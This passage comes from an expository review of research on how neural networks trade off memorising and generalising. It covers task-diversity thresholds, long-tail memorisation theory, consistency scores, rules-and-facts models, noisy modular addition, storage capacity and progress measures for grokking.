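N is the number of updates. L_G and L_M are the average losses of the two predictors on the training tasks, and K_G and K_M are their complexities in bits. The researchers fit the constants α, β and γ to the networks. The part before the minus sign is the evidence for the memorising predictor, which grows with training because that predictor has the lower loss. The part after it is a fixed penalty for the memorising predictor's greater complexity, since it has to include a list of all the tasks.

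To see how the formula produces a delayed shift, suppose α is 0.5, γ times the difference in loss is 0.05, and the complexity term is 10.

| Updates | Evidence from the loss | Log-odds | Memorising predictor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 5 | −5 | 0.7% |
| 40,000 | 10 | 0 | 50% |
| 90,000 | 15 | 5 | 99.3% |

The last column converts the log-odds into a probability, which the formula uses as the memorising predictor's share of the network's output. If that share is 31%, the predicted answer in the urn example is 0.31 × 0.60 + 0.69 × 0.17, or about 0.30.

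Under this trade-off, a network generalises early because the simpler predictor has the advantage until enough evidence builds up against it. The network later memorises because the evidence keeps growing while the complexity term stays the same. A larger pool makes the list of tasks longer and the difference in loss smaller, so the network generalises for longer. If training ends before the shift to memorisation, the network appears to have passed a threshold in task diversity.

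### How well the formula fits

Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the three constants to 80% of the combinations of task diversity and training time and held out the other 20%. They fitted one set of constants to each group of 11 training runs, which differed in task diversity, and repeated this for 72 groups with different network widths, input lengths and numbers of dimensions. The formula did not use the networks' weights.

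In linear regression, the mean R² between the formula's predictions and the networks' was 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. In classification, the mean agreement was 0.92. For the urns, the mean rank correlation, which measures how similarly two sets of numbers are ordered, was 0.97. The predicted share of the memorising predictor also had a correlation of at least 0.98 with the measured relative distance in all three settings, although the researchers had not fitted the formula to that quantity. Removing any of the three constants made the fit clearly worse.

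These figures are impressive for a formula with three constants, but part of the success comes from the two predictors themselves. They are the ideal solutions for these tasks, and where they nearly agree, almost any mixture of them will match a network that has learned the task. The correlation with relative distance tests the formula more directly, because it concerns how the mixture changes.

The formula also predicts when generalisation will fade. Setting the log-odds to zero gives

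N* = [complexity term / (γ × difference in loss)]^(1/(1−α)),

where N* is the number of updates at which the two predictors have equal shares. With the made-up numbers above, N* is 40,000, and doubling the complexity term quadruples it to 160,000. Because extra tasks also reduce the difference in loss, the wait should grow faster than in proportion to the number of tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues tested this with urns, in runs of 2 million updates for 256 urns and 10 million for 512. The measured times grew as predicted at first, but in the last two cases the networks took longer to memorise than the formula implied.

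Raventós and colleagues measured a different moment, when the network is closest to ridge regression before it starts moving away. For pools of up to 1,024 tasks, the time to reach this moment grew roughly as the square root of the number of tasks. The two results are compatible, because a network can start moving away from ridge regression early and still take a long time to reach the halfway point. But an estimate of how long generalisation lasts depends heavily on which moment we choose.

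Wider networks memorised more, and the fitted β fell as width increased. Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that larger networks penalise complexity less. They fitted β separately for each width, so the formula describes this effect but did not predict its size.

The networks departed from the formula in one systematic way. Under the formula, the memorising predictor's share should eventually approach 100%, but at a constant learning rate it often levelled off lower. Gradually reducing the learning rate brought some networks closer to the prediction, but not reliably. In one regression setting, it worked when the learning rate had warmed up over the first 500 updates and failed when the warm-up took 5,000.

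### Is the threshold permanent?

According to the formula, any network trained for long enough should memorise if the memorising predictor has a lower loss. Raventós and colleagues concluded that networks above the threshold only get closer to ridge regression, but Wurgaft and colleagues dispute this. In networks trained on 256 or 512 regression tasks, the relative distance rose throughout the 100,000 updates, even though the networks kept generalising.

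However, these networks were getting closer to both predictors. Suppose a network's distance from the generalising predictor falls from 3 to 2 and its distance from the memorising predictor falls from 5 to 3, while the two predictors are 4 apart. Its relative distance rises from 0.25 to 0.38, although it has become better at generalising. A rising relative distance is therefore compatible with what Raventós and colleagues observed. Wurgaft and colleagues expect the distance from the generalising predictor to start growing eventually, as it does with fewer tasks, but they acknowledge that this may take very long training. Raventós and colleagues trained some small transformers above the threshold for 2 million updates and did not see this growth, but their training was finite and used a falling learning rate. Neither group's experiments can rule out the other group's conclusion about unlimited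 training.

### Measuring complexity by compressing files

The complexity term is the weakest part of the account. The ideal measure is the length of the shortest program that computes a predictor, but no method can calculate this length in general. Wurgaft and colleagues instead write each predictor as a short Python program, add any data it needs, such as the table of training urns, and compress the files with four standard tools. They use the smallest compressed size as their estimate.

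Measuring complexity by compressed program size works well for comparing a long list of tasks with a short one. It is less reliable for comparing two methods, because a few lines of Python may be easy or hard for a transformer to carry out. In three classification settings, the networks memorised small pools more readily than the formula predicted. The two programs compressed to about the same size, but the networks behaved as if storing a few items was much simpler than copying from the input. Wurgaft and colleagues multiplied the size of the generalising program by 5 in these settings, which restored most of the fit. They disclose this adjustment, which affects only three of the 72 sets of runs, but it shows that compressed size can be a poor measure of what is simple for a network.

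In *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*, Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) also propose a trade-off between loss and complexity that shifts during training, but they estimate complexity from the trained networks, using the learning coefficient. This measure reflects what is simple for a transformer. However, it applies to a particular network and cannot be computed for an ideal predictor, so, as Wurgaft and colleagues point out, the resulting account is only qualitative and does not predict when the shift will happen.

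Carroll and colleagues also looked for the two predictors without assuming them. They trained transformers on regression pools of different sizes that all contained one common task. They recorded every network's predictions on 512 sequences from that task at many points in training, and used principal component analysis to find the directions in which the predictions varied most. The second direction lined up with the difference between the pool-based predictor and ridge regression, although the analysis included neither predictor's outputs. For pools of intermediate size, the networks' paths bent towards ridge regression before turning to the pool-based predictor.

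This is useful because calculating the relative distance requires knowing both predictors beforehand, and the generalising one depends on the distribution the tasks are drawn from. However, the first two directions accounted for only 27.5% of the variation in the predictions. A line between two predictors is a good summary of the change that matters for memorising, but it leaves out much of what happens during training.

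### When one mechanism looks like two

Even a perfect fit to the formula would not prove that the network contains a memoriser and a generaliser whose outputs it combines. Such a pair could produce the answer of 0.30 in the urn example, but so could a network that has stored no urns. If that network adds 3 to each count instead of 1, it gives red a probability of (0 + 3)/(4 + 6) = 0.30.

Other sequences would show the difference. After four red balls, the counting network would output 0.70, while a mixture with a 31% memorising share would output 0.84. Because Wurgaft and colleagues tested many sequences, they can rule out simple alternatives of this kind, but not a single circuit that computes the mixture directly, since its outputs would be the same on every sequence. They accept that their account does not describe a mechanism.

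The mixture is also simpler than what an ideal reasoner would do. In the formula, the memorising predictor's share depends on the task diversity and the amount of training, not on the input. But some inputs are evidence about which predictor to trust. The chance of four blue balls in a row is 1 in 5 if every proportion of red is equally likely, and about 1 in 78 if the balls come from one of the two training urns. An ideal reasoner who saw four blue balls would therefore shift towards the generalising predictor. Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the formula to sequences from the training tasks, where such surprises are rare, and name unfamiliar tasks as an important next step.

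### Four predictors on Markov chains

In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) examined the internals of two-layer transformers trained on a limited pool of Markov chains with ten symbols. This setting needs four predictors. Two of them generalise, one using the counts of single symbols in the sequence and the other using the counts of pairs. The other two memorise. Each uses one of these kinds of count to recognise which chain from the pool produced the sequence, then predicts with that chain's stored probabilities.

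Every network began by generalising from single-symbol counts, much like the networks of Edelman and colleagues. Each network's later behaviour depended on the number of chains.

| Chains in the pool | After generalising from single symbols, the network |
|---|---|
| Below about 94 | Memorises, at first from single symbols and then from pairs |
| From about 94 to about 7,000 | Generalises from pairs, and later memorises |
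| Above about 7,000 | Generalises from pairs, apparently for good |

To find the circuits, Gibson and colleagues replaced the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measured how much the output changed. Networks that generalised from pairs had an induction head, the circuit that Edelman and colleagues described, which looks up what followed earlier occurrences of the current symbol. Networks that memorised from pairs instead converted each neighbouring pair of symbols into a list of numbers and averaged these lists over the whole sequence. This average, which Gibson and colleagues call a task vector, identified the chain, and a later part of the network turned it into predictions. When Gibson and colleagues transplanted the task vector from a sequence of chain B into a network that was reading chain A, the network predicted as if it were reading chain B.

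In this setting, the two kinds of behaviour come from different circuits. But the experiments suggest that loss and complexity don't fully explain which one a network learns. Gibson and colleagues attribute the lower threshold to a race between the two circuits. The time a network needs to form an induction head hardly depends on the number of chains, whereas memorising takes longer when there are more of them. When they slowed down the learning of the induction head without changing the rest of the network, the threshold roughly doubled. When they sped up memorising by giving the network the identity of the chain, the threshold rose about tenfold. Slowing down the induction head moved the threshold even though it doesn't change how complex either solution is or how well it fits the data.

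With 94 chains, some networks formed an induction head early and others still had none after 50,000 updates, although they differed only in their random starting weights. Wurgaft and colleagues' formula assigns a single share to each combination of task diversity and training time, so it can't represent both outcomes.

The upper threshold matters to the dispute about whether generalisation can be permanent. Gibson and colleagues measured how long networks generalised from pairs before their training loss fell below what generalising allows. This period lengthened so steeply with the number of chains that their fitted curve goes to infinity at about 7,000 chains. A separate estimate, based on the proportion of chains that the networks memorised, puts the limit at about 5,000. They suggest that the network runs out of capacity to turn task vectors into the right stored probabilities. If they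 are right, networks above the limit would never memorise, as Raventós and colleagues supposed, whereas the formula predicts that they eventually will whenever memorising has a lower loss. The limit is an extrapolation, because no experiment can run long enough to show that a network never memorises.

Gibson and colleagues also tested whether the memorising circuit can generalise. They built a simplified network that could form task vectors but not an induction head. The network memorised when there were few chains, but with many chains and a task vector of about 100 numbers, enough for one number per pair of symbols, its predictions on new chains approached those of the ideal generaliser. Either an induction head or a task vector can therefore produce a relative distance close to 0.

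## The view that networks store rules and exceptions together

In modular addition, one rule covers every case, so a network could compute any answer it memorises. Much real data includes exceptions to its rules. To handle English well, for example, a network has to learn the regular endings and also store irregular forms such as "went". On this view, memorising and generalising serve different purposes, and a network that does only one of them makes avoidable mistakes on new cases. The argument is strongest for rare exceptions, where storing a single example looks most like overfitting.

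### Rare cases that appear only once

Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, turned the argument into a theorem. He treats a class of photographs, such as birds, as a mixture of subgroups, where one subgroup might be a single species seen from one angle. In many datasets these subgroups have a long tail, with a few common ones and many rare ones. He assumes that a learner often can't predict a subgroup's label until it has seen an example from that subgroup.

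Suppose a training set has 10,000 photographs. Of all photographs, not just those in the training set, 80% come from common subgroups. Another 10% come from 1,000 uncommon subgroups, each supplying one photograph in 10,000. The last 10% come from 100,000 very rare subgroups, each supplying one in a million.

| Subgroups | Number that appear exactly once in training | Share of new photographs that come from those |
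|---|---|---|
| 1,000 uncommon | about 370 | 3.7% |
| 100,000 very rare | about 990 | 0.1% |

If one example is enough to learn a subgroup's label, storing the labels of all 1,360 lone photographs lets the learner correctly label a further 3.8% of new photographs. Nearly all of this benefit comes from the 370 in the top row. But the learner has seen each of these subgroups only once, so it can't tell them from the other 990 and has to store all the labels to get the benefit.

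Feldman's theorem puts a price on failing to do so:

expected error ≥ best possible error + τ × (number of once-seen examples that the learner gets wrong).

Here τ is the average frequency of a subgroup, given that it appeared exactly once in training. In the example, it is about 0.28 in 10,000. Feldman also works out a standard long-tailed case, in which the frequency of the i-th most common subgroup is proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 subgroups and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are the only one from their subgroup, and τ is about 0.47 in 50,000. If there are ten classes, the best possible error is about 15%, and a learner that does not fit these examples has an error about 7 percentage points higher.

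The same reasoning applies to some wrong labels. If a lone example's label is more likely to be right than any other label, storing it is the best choice, even though some stored labels will be wrong. But storing a wrong label can do harm when the example belongs to a common subgroup, where the correct label can be learned from similar examples. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), a survey, cautions that memorising may lower performance when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far the theory extends to typical datasets.

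Feldman also formally defined memorising a label. An example's memorisation score is the probability that a network gets it right after training on the full dataset, minus the probability that it gets it right after training on the dataset without that example. If those probabilities are 98% and 20%, the score is 0.78. The average score over a dataset equals the generalisation gap, in expectation. Like the gap, the average does not detect stored items that recur in the data. For example, removing one occurrence of "went" from a large body of English makes almost no difference, so each occurrence scores about zero.

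### Removing the memorised photographs

Measuring the score directly for a dataset of 50,000 images would take millions of training runs, because each image needs its own set of networks trained without it. In *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, Feldman and Zhang (2020) reduced this to thousands by training each network on a random 70% of the images. For every image, they could then compare the networks trained on it with the roughly 30% that were not. They used 2,000 networks for ImageNet and 4,000 for CIFAR100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes.

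About 32% of the ImageNet training images had a memorisation score of at least 0.3. Removing them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, while removing the same number of random images lowered it by about 2.6. The memorised images were therefore slightly more useful than average.

The theory also predicts that a stored example will help with new cases from its own subgroup and do almost nothing for the rest. To test this, Feldman and Zhang looked for pairs of training and test images from the same class. The training image needed a memorisation score of at least 0.25, and training on it had to raise accuracy on the test image by at least 15 percentage points. They found 1,015 such pairs in CIFAR100. The pairs contained 888 of the 10,000 test images, and 774 of these depended on a single training image. Retraining without the training images in the pairs lowered test accuracy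 from 76.06% to 73.52%. The 888 test images accounted for 2.38 points of this 2.54-point loss, as accuracy on them fell from 72% to 45%.

That closely matches the prediction, but part of the effect comes from near-duplicates and shots from the same series, which are common in CIFAR100. When a training image raised accuracy on its partner by more than 40 points, the two were almost always related in one of these ways. Recognising a second copy of a stored photograph is weak evidence about how networks learn rare kinds of object. However, the gain was smaller in more than 80% of the pairs, and most of those pairs showed similar objects in unrelated photographs.

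Feldman and Zhang also tested whether memorisation happens in the last layer. They trained one network on all of CIFAR100, froze every layer except the last, and retrained only that layer on random subsets. This gave 38 images a score of at least 0.25, compared with 18,099 when they trained whole networks. Evidently the earlier layers had already done most of the memorising, by representing unusual images much like ordinary members of their class.

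If the long-tail argument is right, anything that limits memorising, such as compressing a network or protecting the privacy of its training data, will reduce accuracy most for under-represented groups. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that stored examples can also be useful beyond their own subgroup, by helping a network handle new combinations of rare features.

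### A score from exception to rule

Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Memorization-Generalization Continuum in Deep Learning*, proposed a related measure that places every example between exception and rule. An example's consistency score is the expected accuracy on that example of networks that did not train on it:

C(x, y) = average over training sets D of P(a network trained on D gives x the label y).

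An example's score is the fraction of networks that classify it correctly after training on sets that leave it out. These training sets all have the same size and come from the same source as the example. If 1,900 out of 2,000 such networks classify a photograph of a chair as a chair, the photograph's score is 0.95.

English verbs show why some scores should be intermediate. "Kiss" follows the general rule and "go" follows none, but "sing", "ring" and "spring" form their past tenses in the same way. A learner that has never seen "ring" might therefore infer "rang" from the other two.

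For CIFAR10, Jiang and colleagues trained 2,000 networks at each of nine training-set sizes, from 10% to 90% of the images, and averaged the results. Most images had high scores, but the scores covered a wide range. High-scoring images within a class looked much alike, while many low-scoring ones were ambiguous or mislabelled. This is good evidence that examples, at least, lie on a continuum.

Accuracy on the lowest-scoring images fell below the 10% chance level as the training sets grew. Jiang and colleagues conjecture that these images resemble another class, and that more regular examples of that class make the network more likely to mislabel them. They compare this to children who say "goed" more often once they have heard more regular verbs.

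Networks usually fit their whole training set, so an example's memorisation score is typically about 1 minus its consistency score, as Feldman and Zhang point out. Both scores take a lot of computation. As a substitute that takes little, Jiang and colleagues used how often a network gets an example wrong over a single training run, which had a correlation of 0.864 with the consistency score.

A low consistency score doesn't show why an example is an exception. An unusual bee and a wasp mislabelled as a bee could have the same score, and an experimenter with a large collection of photographs has no complete list of the labelling mistakes. With a synthetic task, the experimenter can keep such a list.

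### One network scored on rules and facts

Farné and colleagues do this in their Rules-and-Facts model, in which some training labels follow a rule and a coin toss decides the rest, which are the facts. The rule is a hidden list of weights, one for each number in the input, and the label is +1 if the weighted sum is positive and −1 if negative. In their main example, 10% of the labels are facts, and there are about 2.2 training examples for each number in the input. That is too little data to determine the rule, so even an ideal predictor, which knows how the data were made but not the hidden weights or which labels are facts, gets the rule's label wrong on 20.08% of new inputs.

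A linear model has the same form as the rule, so it generalises well only if its weights line up with the hidden ones. The coin-toss labels are independent of the hidden weights, so a model that has learned the rule perfectly gets only half of the facts right. Changing its weights to fit more of the facts moves them away from the rule. Regularisation, here a penalty on large weights, controls this trade-off, but no setting lets the model both generalise well and recall the facts well.

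Kernel methods have a way round the problem. They predict from the similarity between a new input and each training input, and the kernel is the function that turns similarity into influence. Farné and colleagues show that when inputs consist of very many numbers, only two properties of the kernel matter, so we can write it as

K(ρ) = μ₁²ρ + μ⋆²ρ²,

where ρ is the similarity of two inputs, which is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

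If each input has 10,000 numbers, the similarity of two unrelated inputs is typically about 0.01 in size. In the first term of the kernel, the small contributions from thousands of training examples add up to a weighted sum of the new input's numbers, as in a linear model, and this sum can align with the rule. The second term squares the similarity, so each contribution is 100 times smaller relative to its coefficient, and the contributions largely cancel, so the term hardly affects the model's answers on new inputs. But when the input is a training example, its similarity to the stored copy is 1, and the second term acts at full strength. The second term can therefore correct the model's answer on one stored input while leaving its other answers almost unchanged.

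The trade-off depends on the ratio μ₁/μ⋆. A high ratio favours the rule and a low one favours storage. If training minimises squared error, the ideal ratio is

μ₁/μ⋆ = 1/√(π/(2(1 − ε)²) − 1),

where ε is the share of facts. This gives 1.03 for 10% facts and 0.83 for 20%. At the ideal ratio, the model recalls every fact and also has the lowest rule error that any kernel of this kind can reach with squared error.

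The table below shows results for the hinge loss, which penalises only answers that are wrong or barely right. The erf and ReLU kernels correspond to infinitely wide networks with a random first layer that never changes. They differ in the function each neuron applies to its input. Erf is an S-shaped curve, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. For each model, Farné and colleagues chose the regularisation that gave the lowest rule error with 10% facts.

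| Predictor | μ₁/μ⋆ | Lowest error on the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Linear model | no second term | 0.2094 |
| Erf kernel | 3.3 | 0.2068 |
| ReLU kernel | 1.7 | 0.2031 |
| Best possible | – | 0.2008 |

The ReLU kernel comes within a quarter of a percentage point of the best possible error. On the rule alone, even the linear model is less than one point behind, and the models differ mainly in recall. With the right regularisation, the ReLU kernel can return nearly all the facts while keeping its rule error low. Neither the erf kernel, with its weaker second term, nor the linear model can do both at once.

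When a kernel both learns the rule and remembers the facts, its rule error falls more slowly than the best possible error as the amount of data grows. With squared error, the kernel's rule error eventually falls in inverse proportion to the square root of the amount of data, while the best possible error falls in inverse proportion to the amount itself. A hundred times as much data would therefore cut the first by a factor of 10 and the second by a factor of 100. Numerical results for the hinge loss look similar. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can match the best possible rate and still remember the facts.

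Farné and colleagues also made a version of the task from CIFAR10, to see what happens when a network learns its own features. Cats were labelled +1 and dogs −1, while cars had random labels and served as the facts. The training set had 6,144 images, including 1,228 cars. After training each network, they froze all but its last layer and refitted that layer with different amounts of regularisation. When the frozen features were random, the network failed to recall a substantial fraction of the car labels at the setting that worked best for new cats and dogs. When the features came from a trained four-layer network, it still recalled every car label at the best setting for cats and dogs. A trained two-layer network was in between.

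Learned features can therefore remove a trade-off that fixed features impose. But these facts were unusually easy to keep apart from the rule, because they all concerned images of cars and none of the other images showed cars. Irregular verbs don't stand out in this way, since an irregular verb like "feel" can look very similar to a regular one like "peel".

### False sums in an addition table

A harder test mixes the exceptions with the regular cases. Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023), in *To grok or not to grok*, trained networks on addition modulo 97 after replacing some of the answers with random ones. Nothing about a pair of numbers indicates whether its answer is false. In one experiment, a network with a single inner layer of 500 neurons trained on half of the addition table, about 4,700 pairs, with 35% of the answers replaced. Without weight decay, it reproduced nearly all the training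 answers, including the roughly 1,600 false ones, and also answered nearly all the held-out pairs correctly.

Because the general solution to modular addition is known, Doshi and colleagues could check which neurons did what. In a neuron that takes part in adding by angles, the weights rise and fall in a regular wave as the input number goes from 0 to 96. They split each neuron's weights into waves of different frequencies and computed the inverse participation ratio,

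(sum of the fourth powers of the wave strengths) / (sum of their squares)².

This is 1 if one wave has all the strength, 1/4 if four waves share it equally and 1/97 if all 97 do.

The neurons formed two groups, one with high ratios and one with low. When Doshi and colleagues deleted neurons one at a time, starting with the lowest ratios, the network lost the false answers but kept the true ones, and held-out accuracy stayed high. When they started with the highest ratios, it lost the rule and kept the false answers. This network therefore stored the rule and the exceptions in largely separate sets of neurons. The result also partly fills a gap in Varma and colleagues' account of competing circuits by locating the memorising neurons, although it doesn't explain how they store an answer.

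With moderate weight decay, the network stored only some of the false answers. With more, it stored none and gave the true sum for those pairs. Training accuracy ended near 65% and held-out accuracy near 100%, so the generalisation gap was negative. These networks first reached high accuracy on both sets and later lost the false answers. With still stronger decay, the network learned the rule but then lost it too, because its weights shrank towards zero.

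Other methods suppressed the false answers too. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, favoured the rule. Doshi and colleagues argue that the general solution survives the loss of some neurons because several can share a frequency. Batch normalisation, which rescales each neuron's output, left the memorising neurons in place but reduced their influence. In small transformers and deeper networks, however, only weight decay suppressed all the false answers.

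Ignoring false sums is an improvement, but nothing in the training data distinguishes an error from a genuine exception. A network that treated irregular verbs the same way would produce "goed" instead of "went". The right amount of weight decay therefore depends on whether the exceptions are errors or genuine, which the experimenter has to learn from another source.

### Increasing the pressure to memorise

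Language models seem to have room for more memorising than ordinary training produces. In *Memory Dial*, Zhang and Emami (2026) trained language models of six sizes, from 82 million weights to 27 billion, under different degrees of pressure to memorise. They took questions from five public tests of knowledge and common sense. For each test, they mixed 50 questions and their answers into the training text, where the models met them repeatedly, and held out another 950. They trained the models with a blend of two losses:

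loss = (1 − a) × ordinary cross-entropy + a × sharpened cross-entropy.

The sharpened version multiplies every logit by 10 before turning the logits into probabilities. Suppose the next word has only two candidates. If the wrong word's logit is 1 higher, sharpening raises the loss from 1.3 to 10. If the right word's logit is 1 higher, sharpening lowers the loss from 0.3 to almost zero. The setting a is the "dial", and Zhang and Emami trained a separate model at each of six values from 0 to 1.

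Accuracy on the seen questions rose with a for every model on every test. The slope ranged from 0.03 to 0.38. A slope of 0.2 means a gain of about 20 percentage points over the full range of a. The slope averaged 0.21 for the largest model and 0.10 for the smallest. Accuracy on the unseen questions stayed about the same.

Zhang and Emami suggest that the sharpened loss reinforces predictions that are already confident, so repeated text benefits most. Their gradient formula does not fit this explanation well. As the example shows, the sharpened loss almost vanishes once the right word is clearly the most probable, and its gradient is largest when another word is more probable.

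Whatever the mechanism, the experiment shows that a language model can memorise more without getting worse at unseen questions. The test is mild because 50 questions take up very little of even the smallest model's capacity. According to the long-tail argument, storing the right examples should improve accuracy on new cases. Accuracy did not improve here, but Zhang and Emami chose the questions at random, so few are likely to be the only example of their kind.

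### How much a network can store

Whether storing exceptions interferes with the rule should depend on the network's capacity. One sign of this is double descent, in which held-out error often falls, rises to a peak and then falls again as a model is made larger. The peak is near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can only just fit its training data. A common explanation is that very few solutions fit the data at the threshold, so fitting a few wrong labels distorts the model's answers everywhere. A much larger model can fit the same labels in many ways, including some that barely affect its answers to other inputs. Farné and colleagues saw a related benefit in their model when widening the network improved the best combinations of recall and rule learning.

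According to theory, a linear model with many weights, trained with the hinge loss, can fit coin-toss labels for up to two examples per weight. Each label carries one bit of information, so the storage limit is two bits per weight.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the equivalent limit for transformers. They trained models on strings of symbols drawn uniformly at random. No rule connects the symbols, so a model can predict its training strings better than chance only by storing information about them, and the improvement measures how much it has stored. For example, if there are 1,024 possible symbols, each one carries 10 bits. If a trained model gives the correct next symbol a probability of 1/4, 2 bits of uncertainty remain, so the model has stored the other 8.

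As the training sets grew, the total amount stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with a million weights can store 3.6 million bits. If each string has 64 of these symbols, or 640 bits, the model can store about 5,600 strings. Trained on 20,000 strings, it could store only 180 bits per string on average.

When a model trained on text runs out of room to memorise, it can learn the text's patterns instead. Morris and colleagues found that models memorised until their capacity was full, and that with still more data they began to generalise and held less information about particular training examples. They call this transition "grokking", although they observed it by comparing models trained on datasets of different sizes, not within a single training run.

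Other measurements give different figures. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the same approach with random labels and small transformers, and found about 0.78 bits per weight. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on synthetic facts about invented people and estimated about 2 bits per weight. In all these studies, capacity grew roughly in proportion to the number of weights, but the highest figure is nearly five times the lowest. The figures may differ partly because the researchers counted different things. Morris and colleagues counted every symbol in a string, while Allen-Zhu and Li counted only the facts, although their models also had to learn the sentences that expressed them. We therefore can't use one figure to calculate how many exceptions any given network can hold.

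Capacity also helps to reconcile this view with the view that memorising and generalising compete. Doshi and colleagues' network had room for the rule and 1,600 false sums, and it kept both when trained without weight decay. With weight decay, it did not keep the false sums. Memorising and generalising can therefore compete when a network is full or when training penalises the weights it uses for storage. When neither applies, the rule and its exceptions can coexist.

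### When stored exceptions protect a bad rule

Bayat and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Pitfalls of Memorization* that memorising exceptions can keep a network relying on a misleading pattern. Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels, and in 95% of the training photographs the cows stand on grass and the camels on sand. The network can learn to classify by background and memorise the remaining 5%. Its training loss is then close to zero, so gradient descent does little to make it use the animal's shape. It will be right on about 95% of new photographs from the same source but wrong on most photographs of cows on beaches. If it couldn't memorise the exceptions, its mistakes on them would keep training it to use shape.

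The consistency score would not reveal this problem. Networks that had not trained on a photograph of a cow on sand would mostly call it a camel, so the photograph would have a low score and look like an exception, even though it fits the true rule. The score compares an example with what networks learn from the rest of the data, and that may not be the true rule.

Feldman's argument assumes that the label of a rare example cannot be inferred from the rest of the training data, and it withstands this objection where that assumption holds. The assumption holds for "went", which no other verb predicts, but not for the cow on sand, because a model can learn what a cow looks like from the other cows. For most natural datasets, nobody knows how many apparent exceptions are of each kind.

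The synthetic tasks described so far can't settle the matter, because their exceptions are random and no better rule would cover them. An experimenter could give the exceptions a rule of their own. For example, in addition modulo 97, the correct answer could be one higher whenever both numbers are above 75, which affects just under 5% of the pairs. A network that had learned this fuller rule would get new pairs above 75 right, while one that had memorised the exceptions one by one would fail on them. If Bayat and colleagues are correct, giving the network more room to memorise should make it less likely to learn the fuller rule.

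## Whether the shift is sudden or gradual

When a network groks, its held-out accuracy stays near chance for a long time and then climbs steeply. Some researchers take the climb as evidence that the network switches between two states, as water does when it freezes. Others think the network learns the rule steadily but that its accuracy improves only near the end. The accuracy curve is consistent with both views, because a quantity can rise steeply even when its cause changes gradually. In Wurgaft and colleagues' formula, for example, the memorising predictor's share rises from under 1% to over 99% as evidence slowly builds up.

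A similar dispute concerns model size. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reported that performance on some tasks is close to random up to a critical scale and well above random beyond it, and described this as a phase transition. Performance can jump between a small trained model and a larger one without jumping during the training of either, so the two disputes need separate evidence.

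### Restricted and excluded loss

Nanda and colleagues built two progress measures to track changes that the accuracy curve doesn't show in their network for addition modulo 113, which ends up adding angles at five frequencies. To compute each measure at a given checkpoint, they wrote the network's scores over all 12,769 input pairs as a sum of waves, deleted some of the waves and calculated the loss from what remained.

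Restricted loss is the network's loss when its output is reduced to a constant and the waves that the rule uses, which are waves in a + b at the five frequencies. It falls as the network gets better at adding by angles, whatever else the network is doing. Excluded loss is the loss when only those waves are removed, and Nanda and colleagues computed it on the training pairs. A table of memorised answers has no regular pattern, so it should spread over all the frequencies, and removing five should barely affect it. If excluded loss rises while the ordinary training loss stays flat, the network has begun to use the rule for pairs that it used to look up.

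| Stage | Epochs | Excluded loss | Restricted loss | Ordinary held-out loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorisation | 0–1,400 | Falls | Stays high | Stays high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | Rises | Starts to fall | Stays high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | Levels off | Keeps falling | Drops suddenly |

So the network had largely built the general circuit before its held-out loss dropped. The drop came during cleanup, when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

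The shift was continuous, but its pace varied. The restricted loss curve bends at about the point where the held-out loss starts to drop, and the sum of the squared weights falls smoothly during circuit formation but sharply during cleanup. Cleanup takes 4,600 of the first 14,000 epochs, so it is fast only relative to the period before it.

Both measures rely on hindsight. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that researchers typically derive a progress measure from the finished mechanism and then apply it to earlier checkpoints. Computing the restricted loss at epoch 5,000, for example, requires knowing which five frequencies the network will end up using. Nanda and colleagues also point out that their measures are specific to small networks on this one task, and that they have no way to predict when the drop will come.

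### Hidden progress on sparse parity

In modular addition, stored answers can hide a rule that the network has already learned. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) found a similar delay in networks that had no fixed set of answers to store, because they received new random strings at every update. The task was sparse parity, also used by Pearce and colleagues, in which the answer depends on whether the sum of a few of the digits is odd or even. With most network designs, the error stayed near 50% for a long time and then fell rapidly.

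Barak and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that gradient descent finds the relevant digits by random search. A random search is at least as likely to succeed on its first try as on any later one, yet none of a million runs succeeded near the start. The time a run took to succeed depended mainly on the starting weights and much less on which strings the network then saw. Extra width should speed up a random search by letting it try more possibilities at once, but beyond a certain width the networks stopped learning any faster.

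Barak and colleagues argue instead that the gradient contains a faint signal from the start. Suppose the strings have 31 digits, two of which are relevant. If we code each digit as +1 or −1, the answer is the product of the two relevant digits. They analyse a single neuron whose weights all start at 1. Their formula implies that, averaged over all strings, the first update pushes each relevant weight up with a strength of 0.072 and each irrelevant weight down with a strength of 0.0025. Individual strings vary so much that it takes a few hundred of them to detect a push of 0.072. With four relevant digits, the push on each relevant weight is only 0.0025, which takes a few hundred thousand strings to detect, though it is still nine times the push on an irrelevant weight.

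The relevant weights can therefore gradually outgrow the others while the network's answers are still no better than guesses. Barak and colleagues tracked this by measuring the largest change in any single weight since the start of training. This measure grew gradually while accuracy was flat, and it distinguished these runs from runs on pure noise. An experimenter can compute it without knowing which digits matter, although Barak and colleagues chose it based on their theory of this task.

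They also proved that a network's error can drop suddenly while its weights change smoothly. Their proof covers a simplified network trained with infinitely small steps on a parity of at least three digits. As the strings get longer, the share of training time this network spends with an error of 49% or more approaches 100%. However, this plateau depends on the network's design as well as the task. In two designs whose neurons raised their input to a power, the error fell roughly linearly from the start.

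### Jumps that come from the scoring

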